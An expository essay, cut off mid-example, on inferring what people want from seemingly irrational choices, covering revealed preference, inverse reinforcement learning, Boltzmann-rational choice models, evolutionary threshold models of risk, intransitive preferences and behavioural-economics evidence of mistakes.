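# Inferring what people want from choices that look irrational

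## How an observer infers wants from choices

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often try to infer what people want from what they choose. A choice looks sensible or foolish only relative to some objective, and the observer usually has to guess that objective. Suppose a young man turns down a steady job and puts his savings into a risky venture that will, on average, earn him less. An observer who assumes that he wants income will conclude that he is reckless or bad at judging odds. Another observer assumes that he wants higher status among the people around him, and concludes that he is choosing well because the venture might raise his status and the steady job never could.

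An objective here is whatever a person's choices aim at, whether or not the person could state it. The young man is adapted from Behavioral Scientist's essay *Rationalizing the “Irrational”*, which takes him from an economic model of men competing for partners. The essay also warns that an observer who is free to invent objectives can make nearly anything look rational. Some economists have taken this approach far. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, for example, proposed that addicts plan their drug use in full knowledge of how it will harm them. Observers therefore need evidence to constrain their guesses about objectives, and the obvious place to look is the choices themselves.

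### Revealed preference

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, hoping to define preference by choice and keep mental states out of economics. In its simplest form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if they pick X from some set that also contains Y.

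That rule allows a person's choices to contradict one another, so economists add a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks X when Y is available, they should never pick Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both.

Sensible people break the axiom, even though it sounds harmless. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. These choices imply that the visitor first preferred tea to going home and then going home to tea. Nobody would call this confused, since the second offer revealed something about the friend. An observer can make the choices consistent by describing the options in more detail (tea, in a house with cocaine in it), but that requires an understanding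 of the situation that the list of choices alone doesn't provide.

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a revealed preference is. Behaviourists take it to be nothing more than the pattern in a person's choices. On this view, a person can be inconsistent but cannot steadily choose against their own preferences, because the preferences are just that pattern. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions that also depend on beliefs. For example, someone picks a degree course because of what they expect it to lead to. Asking whether the young man is mistaken about his own good requires something like the mentalist view.

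### Inverse reinforcement learning

Samuelson's rule deals with single choices from a menu. A career is a long run of choices, each of which changes what is on offer next. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a formal problem, extends the idea to such sequences. The usual set-up has these parts:

- A *state* is a situation the person can be in. For the young man it might record his job, his savings and his reputation.
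- An *action* is something he can do in a state, such as taking the job or investing.
- A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- A *reward function* gives a numerical score to states and actions. It stands for his objective.
- A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between zero and one that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.
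- A *policy* is a full description of what he does in every state, or of how probable each action is there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function as given and finds a policy that maximizes the expected total, $R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step *t*. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function behind a given policy or record of behaviour. Ng and Russell already saw that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

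Economists have used a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes the system then recommended were 16 to 24 percent better on the developers' measure of quality.

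How much it matters that an inferred reward function is correct depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system that only has to imitate someone can use a wrong account of their intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. The account has to be right if the system's purpose is to find out what the person wants.

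### From objective to behaviour: the Boltzmann rule

Any method that infers an objective from behaviour must assume something about how objectives produce behaviour. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*. For example, if an observer assumes that a chess player always finds the best move, and the player loses their queen by mistake, the observer has to conclude that the player wanted to lose it.

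That observer is using the simplest behavioural model, perfect choice. Under this model, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as that of every other option the person had. This is Samuelson's rule in new notation. To apply it, the observer has to make assumptions about what the options were. When someone switches a robot off, for example, Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice between switching it off and leaving it alone, although nobody presented the person with those options.

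Because people slip, most work on learning from human behaviour assumes noisy choice instead. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks better options more often but not always, according to this rule:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

- $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that action: the reward it brings now, plus the discounted reward to expect afterwards if the person acts as well as possible from then on. For a one-off choice it is just the reward of the option.
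- exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every action *a′* available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to one.
- β, the *rationality parameter*, is zero or more and measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose one of two options is worth one unit more than the other. With β at zero, the person picks between them at random. With β at 1, they pick the better one 73 percent of the time, and with β at 3, 95 percent. As β grows, that percentage approaches 100.

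Only the product of β and the value enters the formula, so doubling every value and halving β changes nothing. An observer therefore cannot estimate β from choices without a known reward function for calibration, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Standard versions hold β fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

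The observer infers an objective by applying Bayes' theorem to the choice rule. The probability of a reward function given a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under that reward function. Suppose the young man is equally likely to want income or status. If he wants income, the job is worth one unit more to him than the venture, and if he wants status, it is worth one unit less. With β at 3, seeing him pick the venture raises the probability that he wants status from 50 to 95 percent.

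The first observer left out status, so income is the only candidate and no number of choices can count against it. If this observer estimates β from a long run of such choices, all of them for the venture, the best fit is zero, which means the man appears to choose at random. The observer has mistaken his own error about what the man wants for irrationality in the man. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions exclude the truth, so more data may not correct it.

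It is also unclear what the noise in the rule represents. Rawat and Rust contrast two readings. In the economists' models, the person always picks the best option but looks erratic because they know things the observer does not, such as a tip from a friend. An early Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning treats the noise as a failure to pick the best option. For a one-off choice, and with a standard assumption about the unseen factors, both readings give the same formula. So the rule can fit someone's choices very well without showing whether they made any errors.

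The rule goes back to an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what other options are available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proves that a version of this condition, together with several others, leads only to the Boltzmann rule, though he intends the conditions as standards for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people. The conditions are doubtful when options resemble each other. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses duplicate options. If the young man values the job and the venture equally, the rule gives each an even chance. If he is also offered a second, identical venture, the rule lowers his chance of taking the job to one in three, although the duplicate gives him no reason to want the job less.

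A more serious complaint is that some human errors are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists examples, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities and reacting to how a question is framed. A model that treats all errors as random can explain a systematic one only through the reward function, where it will look like something the person wants.

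### Three ways to get the objective wrong

Even with a good behavioural model, an observer can be wrong about what a person wants. The simplest mistake is to pick the wrong quantity. For example, if the observer assumes a young man wants income when he actually wants status, his choices will seem irrational only when the higher-status option pays less.

Observers also mistake a means for an end. People want many things for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. People can also pursue a means for months. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, mention a student who studies every night to do well in a test. Someone who sees only the evenings could conclude that the student loves studying. This observer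 has correctly identified the *proximate objective*, the goal that directly motivates the person, but has missed the *ultimate objective* it serves, which here is the student's own goal of doing well in the test.

Another mistake is to confuse a motive with the function for which it evolved. The biologist Ernst Mayr separated proximate questions, about how an organism's mechanisms work, from ultimate ones, about why organisms came to be that way. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded this into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, classes mechanism and individual development as proximate, and evolutionary history and adaptive significance as ultimate. Mayr's best example was a warbler that set off south from New Hampshire one night in August. It migrates because ancestors that did the same reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* stresses,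 in its account of Mayr, that the bird need not have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal.

People often want something without wanting the outcome that caused the desire to evolve. For example, humans evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, but a couple using contraception wants sex without wanting children.

A person's further end is easy to confuse with an evolved function, because biologists and planners both speak of something "ultimate". Behavioral Scientist's essay says clearly that evolution did not make people pursue reproduction as such, yet at one point it calls evolutionary objectives a person's "actual" ones. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would still want the thing after learning that the reason no longer holds. The student will probably stop studying on hearing that the test is off, because the test was the student's own reason.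 Someone with a sweet tooth will still want cake after hearing that calories are no longer scarce. The method is rough because habits can outlive their reasons. The young man would pick the venture whether he wanted status in order to find a partner or for its own sake. Status is a means to an end of his own in the first case, while in the second, partners come in only through the evolutionary past that gave him the taste for status.

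### When the mistake is the person's own

In all of these cases, the observer has made the mistake. The person choosing can also make mistakes, even when the observer is right about what they want.

Some choices look irrational because the person has a mistaken belief. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes they knew it was closed, the best explanation is that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and only in the last case has the observer misread the objective. Other mistakes are failures of planning. Chess players want to win and still miss winning moves. No human can beat the best programs, which Rawat and Rust take as evidence that people are not perfect optimisers. Still others are failures of self-control,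 as when someone who cares a great deal about finishing a paper puts it off until the last possible day. Systematic departures from what would best serve the person's own objective are called *biases*.

Such errors are easier to study in games because the rules define the objective. Rawat and Rust report work on professional tennis players in which the economists could assume that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer from the serves what the players believed about their chances, and they argued that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. Outside games, the observer isn't given the objective, and an odd choice may come from a false belief, a weak will or a want the observer hasn't considered.

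When a choice looks irrational, researchers disagree about whether to suspect that the observer has misjudged what the person wants or that the person has made a mistake. Some think the observer has usually assumed the wrong objective. In one model, for example, income is of little use to a man until it passes the threshold for attracting a partner. Many behavioural economists and psychologists think people often fail by their own standards, even if they also want things the observer has missed. The most sceptical view, supported by a mathematical proof, is that an observer cannot tell a mistake from a different want by looking at choices alone.

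## The view that the observer has the wrong objective

Some economists and evolutionary psychologists think that choices often look irrational because the observer has assumed the wrong objective. Economic models usually assume that people want to consume as much as they can afford, so a choice that lowers someone's expected income looks like a mistake. In *Not so irrational*, Jason Collins takes an example from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Landowners in nineteenth-century Ireland refused to give up their land even when heavily in debt. Dyson attributed this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. But land also brought status and political power, as Dyson acknowledged, and Collins argues that someone who values those above money has no reason to sell. He thinks behavioural economists often report a bias when they have not understood what the person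 wanted.

Collins accepts that people make small errors. For example, they may use less electricity when a display shows them the cost, which suggests they had been misjudging it. But he says a higher price would reduce their use far more, and that studying the error distracts from their sensible response to price.

Anyone can invent a story like this after the event. A model is more useful because it predicts when people will take risks and when they won't.

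### A threshold for attracting a partner

*An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk* (Rubin and Paul, 1979) replaced consumption as the objective with the number of partners a man attracts. As Collins (2011) explains in *What is the objective?*, a man in this model needs a certain income to attract or support one partner. Extra income that leaves him below that level does nothing for him. The value of income jumps at the threshold and then rises only slowly, because a second partner would take a very large increase in income.

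If the slow rise above the threshold is small enough to ignore, the value *U* of an income *x* is

$$U(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < T \\ 1 & \text{if } x \ge T \end{cases}$$

where *T* is the threshold. The average value of a gamble is then just the probability that it leaves the man with at least *T*. He should pick whatever makes that probability highest, even if it lowers his average income.

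Here is an example with invented numbers. The threshold is 50. A young man without a partner can take a safe job that pays 30, or a venture that pays 100 with probability 0.2 and 5 otherwise. Some years later he earns 60 and has a partner, and someone offers him a bet that wins 20 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 otherwise.

| Option | Average income | Chance of reaching 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Young man takes the job | 30 | 0% |
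| Young man takes the venture | 24 | 20% |
| Older man refuses the bet | 60 | 100% |
| Older man accepts the bet | 64 | 60% |

He takes a venture that loses him 6 on average and later refuses a bet that would gain him 4, so both choices are wrong if judged by income. Both are right if judged by the threshold, because the venture is the only option that can get him a partner and the bet could make him lose the one he has.

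No constant attitude to risk explains both choices if the man's objective is income. If he disliked risk at every level of income, he would never take the venture, which is less certain than the job and pays less on average, and if he enjoyed risk at every level, he would accept the bet. An observer who fits the Boltzmann rule to average income would again estimate β to be zero.

Rubin and Paul meant the model to explain how a taste for risk evolved. Men who gambled when they had no partner would have left more children than men who settled for a safe income below the threshold, so the taste would have spread. Men with partners had little to gain from gambling, which would explain why older people are more cautious. On this account, the young man who picks the venture may just like taking risks.

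Natural selection depends on how many children people have, but it may also have left them with a taste for risk, status or partners. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain that people can learn little from their own few children. Suppose one way of living produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise, and another way has the odds reversed. Someone who tries each way once, then sticks with the one that produced more children (or tosses a coin after a tie), ends up with the worse way a third of the time. Someone born with a liking for the better way always chooses it, because that liking reflects the experience of a great many ancestors. An observer should therefore expect people to want the things, possibly many, that used to lead to children.

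The threshold doesn't have to involve partners either. In a model by Hopkins, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, society rewards people with status. The poorest people seek out risk if the lowest status is bad enough, because they have little to lose. Hopkins concludes that disadvantaged people behave rationally when they take risks in a society with very unequal social rewards.

### Low pay and high danger in a Chicago gang

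Collins thinks the threshold model might explain a well-known puzzle about crime. In *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (2000), Steven Levitt and Sudhir Venkatesh studied the accounts of a Chicago drug gang. The average member earned little more than the minimum wage. Over the four years studied, a member could expect more than two wounds and nearly six arrests, and had a 27 percent chance of dying, or about 7.6 percent each year if the danger was constant.

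The gang shared its money very unequally, and Levitt and Venkatesh concluded that the main economic attraction was the prospect of getting rich later, not the current wage. But they judged that economic factors alone were unlikely to explain why people joined, because the chance of becoming a leader was too slim to make up for the danger.

In his essay for Behavioral Scientist, Collins suggests that gang members may have wanted something other than the highest average income. If a man needs income or status above some threshold, a steady, low-paid legal job gives him no chance of reaching it, while the gang gives him some chance. A man with that objective could sensibly join, even knowing the odds.

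This explanation fits the figures, but it would fit almost any figures. Under a strict threshold, a man would prefer a 1 percent chance of success to certain failure, however likely he is to be killed on the way, so a high death rate isn't evidence against the explanation. A more realistic model would give some weight to staying alive, if only because a living man can try again next year, and then it would matter whether the chance of death was 27 percent or 5 percent. Collins doesn't offer the evidence that would test his idea most directly, such as whether the men who joined were mostly single or whether members became more careful once they had a partner.

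The puzzle also depends on the place. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, compared the Chicago gang with drug dealers in Managua, Nicaragua, who earned much more than the local median wage. This was partly because the labour markets differed and partly because the Managua trade was less centralised. An observer who assumed that dealers wanted money would have had much less to explain in Managua. Dealers in both cities may also have wanted status, but an observer would have reason to look for a motive besides money only in Chicago, where the pay doesn't explain the choice.

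### Deep rationality

The man in Rubin and Paul's model has one objective all his life, but other researchers think that people switch between several. Collins (2013), in *Deep Rationality*, reviews a 2009 paper of the same name by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues. They argue that people evolved separate decision rules for separate problems, such as gaining status, finding a mate, staying safe and looking after kin. The rule a person uses depends on their surroundings, their sex, their stage of life and the kind of relationship they are looking for. Choices that look inconsistent to an observer who compares them may each be a good solution to the problem the person faced at the time. Kenrick and colleagues call such choices "deeply rational".

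Their main example is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Behavioural economists usually treat this as a general feature of how people choose, but Kenrick and colleagues expect it to vary with a person's motive. They predict that men thinking about finding a mate will take more financial risks. They don't expect the same change in women, because men care less about a partner's money and women know it. Among friends, they expect both sexes to normally guard against losses, although this too might reverse in men with a mate in mind.

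The theory also covers choices that involve no gamble. Suppose a colleague's promotion makes a worker anxious about status, and the worker starts staying late at the office. Wages and required hours haven't changed, so an observer who assumes fixed preferences between work and leisure will find the new behavior hard to explain. Deep rationality explains it as the result of a change in the worker's motive.

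Kenrick and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what people look for in a partner, treating some traits as necessities and others as luxuries, as economists do with goods. A woman who needs a partner with enough resources to raise children will put that first, but once plenty of men have enough, she can pay more attention to other traits. If men and women count different traits as necessities, their preferences should differ most when those traits are scarce and become more alike when they are plentiful, which researchers could check.

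Collins likes the approach because he thinks behavioural economics without it is just a list of biases, but he finds gaps in it. One is that Kenrick and colleagues conflate loss aversion with risk aversion. Prospect theory, the standard account of loss aversion, holds that people often seek risk when all their options are losses. For example, someone might gamble to avoid a moderately likely loss.

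A bigger gap is that the paper only briefly discusses why evolution produced separate rules instead of one general rule. Collins says evolutionary psychologists have dealt with this elsewhere, and that economists will want to hear the explanation. The answer matters for inferring objectives because, without some limit on the number of rules, a researcher could propose a new one for every odd choice. The rules evolved to help people's ancestors reproduce, so a choice can be deeply rational and still bad for the person who makes it today.

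### When good choices go round in a circle

People who defend a choice by proposing a different objective usually accept that choices should at least be consistent. Most theories of choice require *transitivity*, meaning that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. A creature whose choices form a cycle can therefore seem to be making a mistake, whatever it wants.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modelled an animal that maximises its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing) and showed that it can still choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. This happens because the options in front of the animal affect what it expects to find later. An option it doesn't pick now can still be useful, since it may protect the animal against a run of bad luck.

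A simple case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal eats twice a day, and the two foods on offer at the first meal will also be there at the second. If it gets nothing at either meal it starves, which is as bad for its fitness as losing 200 units of food. There are three foods:

- A gives 30 units half the time and nothing otherwise.
- B gives 10 units nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise.
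- C always gives 10 units.

The table shows the best first choice from each pair, assuming that the animal also makes the best choice at the second meal.

| Foods on offer | Best first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | Starting with A gives 27.5 units on average and starting with C gives 25. If A fails, C prevents starvation. |
| B and C | C | Starting with C gives 20 units and starting with B gives 19. |
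| A and B | B | Starting with A gives 27 units on average and starting with B gives 23.4, but A raises the risk of starving from 1 to 5 percent, which costs another 8 units. |

The animal picks A over C, C over B, and B over A, even though its objective stays the same and it makes no errors. It picks A over C because A is worth trying when C is there to fall back on, and it picks B over A because A is too dangerous without C.

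McNamara and Houston later reached a similar result with Pete Trimmer for options that take different amounts of time. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has a year. House A takes four months and makes 30, and house B takes twelve months and makes 50. If those are the only houses, B is better. But if house C will come up for sale in four months, takes eight months and makes 40, A becomes better than B, because the developer can buy A and then C and make 70 in total.

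These choices are inconsistent only if the observer describes them in too little detail. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* points out that someone can prefer A to B when they expect more B later, without preferring A to B in all circumstances. Once the description includes what the animal expects, its preferences are no longer circular. A list of choices leaves out what the chooser learned from the options, as it did with the visitor who left when the friend offered cocaine.

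That makes a circle weak evidence of error, but it is not evidence of a hidden objective either. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports an experiment in which worms chose between pairs of smells. At certain doses, the worms preferred the first smell to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. Differences in taste between worms did not explain the circle. The researchers traced it to the way the smells affect one another inside single sensory neurons. The circle seems to come from how the worm's nose works, so there is no need to suppose that the worm was insuring itself against anything.

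Circular preferences may also be rare. Dana and Davis-Stober, two of the researchers who re-examined the psychologist Amos Tversky's famous 1969 study and more than 20 other studies, found no unambiguous evidence that people or animals have intransitive preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, and says that some may arise when a single test mixes different motives. So Houston and colleagues' model rebuts an argument about what inconsistency proves, but it probably doesn't explain much of the behaviour that people call irrational.

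### Can any behaviour count as rational?

The main objection to this view is that if some objective will always make a choice look sensible, we learn nothing about the choice by calling it rational.

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction is the usual example. Under this theory, a smoker who keeps smoking can be explained by assuming that the pleasure is worth the harm they foresaw, and one who quits by assuming that the drawbacks have grown. Critics object that the theory leaves no way for a smoker to make a mistake.

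In *Rationality and subjectivity*, the economist Eli Dourado addresses a reader's version of the same worry. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Many players give some away. Perhaps they value a good self-image more than the cash, but the reader points out that this kind of explanation can always be given and ends in a tautology.

Dourado agrees that people are not fully rational. He argues that reasoning, like eyesight, evolved only until further improvement brought little advantage, so neither is perfect. So even someone who uses evolution to defend odd choices has a reason to expect errors. Still, Dourado thinks assuming rationality is a good discipline. When people say that a company is acting irrationally, he finds that they often don't know the model that would explain its behavior. To keep the assumption from becoming a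 tautology, he recommends common sense and simple explanations. That rules out far-fetched objectives, but it doesn't help much with the young man, since "he wants status" and "he is bad at judging odds" are both simple.

Evolution could help by ruling out some objectives. *Recent Developments in Evolution* argues that an evolutionary explanation for a taste is useful only if it tells us more than that people have the taste. The paper concludes that it is not yet clear whether such explanations do, because researchers can build evolutionary models of so many things.

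Rubin and Paul's model shows what passing would involve. An economist could explain both of the man's choices without mentioning partners, by saying that income becomes much more valuable to him at 50. Including partners improves the explanation only if it helps predict something further, such as where the jump will be for other men. Suppose a man needs 50 to attract a partner in one town and 40 in another. The model then predicts that men with an income of 45 will gamble in the first town and be careful in the second. If they behave alike in both towns, partners don't help explain their choices, even though the model still fits the original man.

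Finding that young men take risks would not be enough to establish Rubin and Paul's explanation, because risk-taking could have evolved for other reasons. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated populations whose members chose between gambles and reproduced according to what they won, with no partners to attract and no thresholds to reach. When 15 strategies competed, risk-neutral choosers did best if choices were fairly reliable, and risk-seekers did best if choices were very noisy. When 1,000 random strategies competed in each of 10,000 simulated environments, the winners tended to be risk-seekers. Wu and Pulcu attribute this to risk-seekers tracking the differences in value between options more precisely, and so making fewer poor choices.

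Biologists who use such models reply that when animals fail to do what a model of ideal behaviour predicts, researchers should use the failure to improve the model (*Irrational choice and the value of information*). The models describe what natural selection favours, and an animal doesn't have to do the calculations itself. This is reasonable as long as the improved model predicts something new. If researchers only adjust it to fit each surprise, their explanation is the same tautology as before.

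Some models have passed this kind of test. A small bird that needs a minimum amount of food to survive faces a threshold much like the young man's. It should take a steady supply of food if that is enough to keep it alive, and gamble if it isn't. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* (2010) describes an experiment that found this pattern in dark-eyed juncos, a kind of North American sparrow. Birds that were taking in more energy than they used preferred a constant reward, those losing energy preferred a variable one, and those in balance were indifferent. This is better evidence than the gang data, because the theory predicts which birds should gamble, and experimenters can change a bird's energy budget and see whether its choices change. It is harder to change how much a man needs to earn to find a partner, though psychologists have tried to manipulate people's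 motives in the laboratory.

Robson and Robalino describe a prediction that seems to have come only from evolutionary theory. Natural selection should have made people dislike a risk that everyone shares more than a risk that each person faces separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each parent has one child or three, with equal probability. If each parent's luck is separate, a large population doubles each generation, and after ten generations it is about 1,000 times as large. If all the parents share the same luck, the whole population either stays the same size or triples each generation. Five good generations and five bad ones then multiply it by only 3⁵, or 243. Each parent faces the same odds in both cases, but the population that shares its luck usually grows more slowly.

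An ordinary theory of choice doesn't predict this, since a person's own chances are the same either way. Ryan Oprea and Robalino tested the idea in laboratory experiments in 2024 and found the difference even when participants shared the risk only with the others in the room.

The result is good evidence that evolutionary reasoning can find preferences that economists would otherwise have missed. But the prediction depends on details of the model. Robson and Robalino report that the difference disappears in a continuous-time version where age doesn't affect a person's chances of having children or dying. When age does affect those chances, the difference generally returns, though it can sometimes reverse. If the experiments had found no difference, a version of the theory could have explained that too.

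## The view that people often fail by their own standards

Many behavioural economists and psychologists think that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that an observer who finds a good reason for every choice will misunderstand them. Some choices would be wrong under almost any objective, so this view doesn't have to start from a guess about what someone wants.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, describe a clear case from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who gave students two decisions:

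- take $240 for sure, or take a 25 percent chance of $1,000
- lose $750 for sure, or take a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Most people who consider the two choices separately take the sure gain in one and gamble on the loss in the other. Together, these give them a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would give them a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Kőszegi and Rabin say that nobody would pick the worse pair after seeing the combined amounts. The observer only has to assume that people would like an extra $10, which is true whether they want it for comfort, status or finding a partner.

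### Overpaying, flipping and correcting oneself

Energy bills are another example. In some markets, rival suppliers sell the same energy at different prices, and customers often fail to find the cheapest when tariffs are complicated. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) are sceptical of much of what economists say about mistakes, but accept that it is reasonable to treat this as a mistake.

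Other choices change with details that shouldn't matter. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Collins explained a similar reluctance to sell among Irish landowners by the status that came with land. That explanation is harder to apply here, since the sellers had only just received their mugs, by chance. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

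Sometimes people decide for themselves that they were wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage helped to found expected utility theory, which tells people to weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred 1 and 4, as many people do. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

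| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets shouldn't affect the decision. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Savage concluded that anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

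This is good evidence about Savage, who had already accepted the theory that his first answers violated, but weaker evidence about people who have never accepted it. Even Savage could have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He decided between the two changes by considering his preference in a third, simpler gamble.

### How bets can reveal a mistaken belief

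Choices can't reveal mistakes, or even wants, without further assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin prove this for an observer who has unlimited data and assumes that the person always chooses perfectly. Let $h(x \mid X)$ be how happy someone is after choosing option *x* from a menu *X*. A perfect chooser picks the option with the highest *h* on each menu. Adding the same large number to *h* for every option on one menu doesn't change how those options rank, so the person's choices stay the same, but having that menu now makes the person happier than having any other. Any pattern of choices therefore fits any claim about which menu is best for someone.

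Asking people to choose between menus of options doesn't solve the problem. In Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme example, a woman would be happiest if a painful death were unavoidable, but she eats cake instead whenever she can. If someone asks whether she wants the option of cake, she can already avoid death, so she says yes. We can rule out such a preference only by common sense. In a more ordinary case, a person who always shares may enjoy sharing, or may share out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked.

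Economists usually infer what people want by assuming that they choose perfectly and that the menu doesn't affect how much they enjoy what they pick. Assumptions like these, about what counts as a person's goal or as an error, are called *normative assumptions*. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest replacing the assumption of perfect choice with a weaker one, such as that people prefer more money to less. An observer can then use simple bets to find out what people believe, and use those beliefs, true or false, to work out what they want.

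In one of their examples, a woman bets on the next toss of a coin. The heads bet pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. The tails bet pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. If both sides are equally likely, the heads bet is better for anyone who prefers more money, because its lower payout is $90 rather than $85. She picks the heads bet when she has seen no tosses, but the tails bet after three heads in a row. With similar bets after three tails, she favours heads. This makes sense if she thinks that a run of one side makes the other side "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

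Next she bets for fruit. After three heads, she can choose a bet that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails, or one that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. She chooses the bet with four. When she hasn't seen any tosses, she prefers bets with five. An observer who insists that she makes no mistakes might have to say that she usually wants more fruit but wants less after a run of heads. An observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy can see that she expects tails and is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges if the coin lands that way. The observer could learn that she prefers oranges to apples only by admitting that she had made a mistake.

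Knowing about the mistake also helps the observer see what would be good for her. After three heads, she takes the tails bet and wins $102.50 on average. If she had to use a fresh coin, with the smaller prize in each bet cut by a dollar, she would take the heads bet and win $104.50 on average. But if she could choose the coin, she might keep the old one because she thinks she can predict it.

A gambler who bets on tails after three heads might simply enjoy making that bet. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that no choice could rule this out, and that an observer always needs some psychological interpretation to call a choice a mistake. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it lets an observer predict her next ones, whereas the explanation based on enjoyment has to be invented afterwards.

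Kőszegi and Rabin also suggest a test of whether people foresee their own choices. Before offering someone candy or an apple, the observer lets her attach a penny to one of them. If she attaches it to the apple and then eats the candy, she probably expected to choose the apple. In an actual experiment with a similar result, researchers asked heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Addicts who were craving a dose offered more than those who were not, although they knew that their present state would make no difference by then. This result is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction.

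Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people who were likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. If smokers choose perfectly, a tax should only make them poorer. Kőszegi and Rabin think the natural explanation is that smoking is often a mistake, though they note that people may also be happier simply because they face different options.

### A procrastinator and a closed café

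An observer who allows for mistakes can still assume the wrong kind. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which takes one unit of effort, or wait. The reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, and after the ninth day she gets nothing. Someone who made no errors would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

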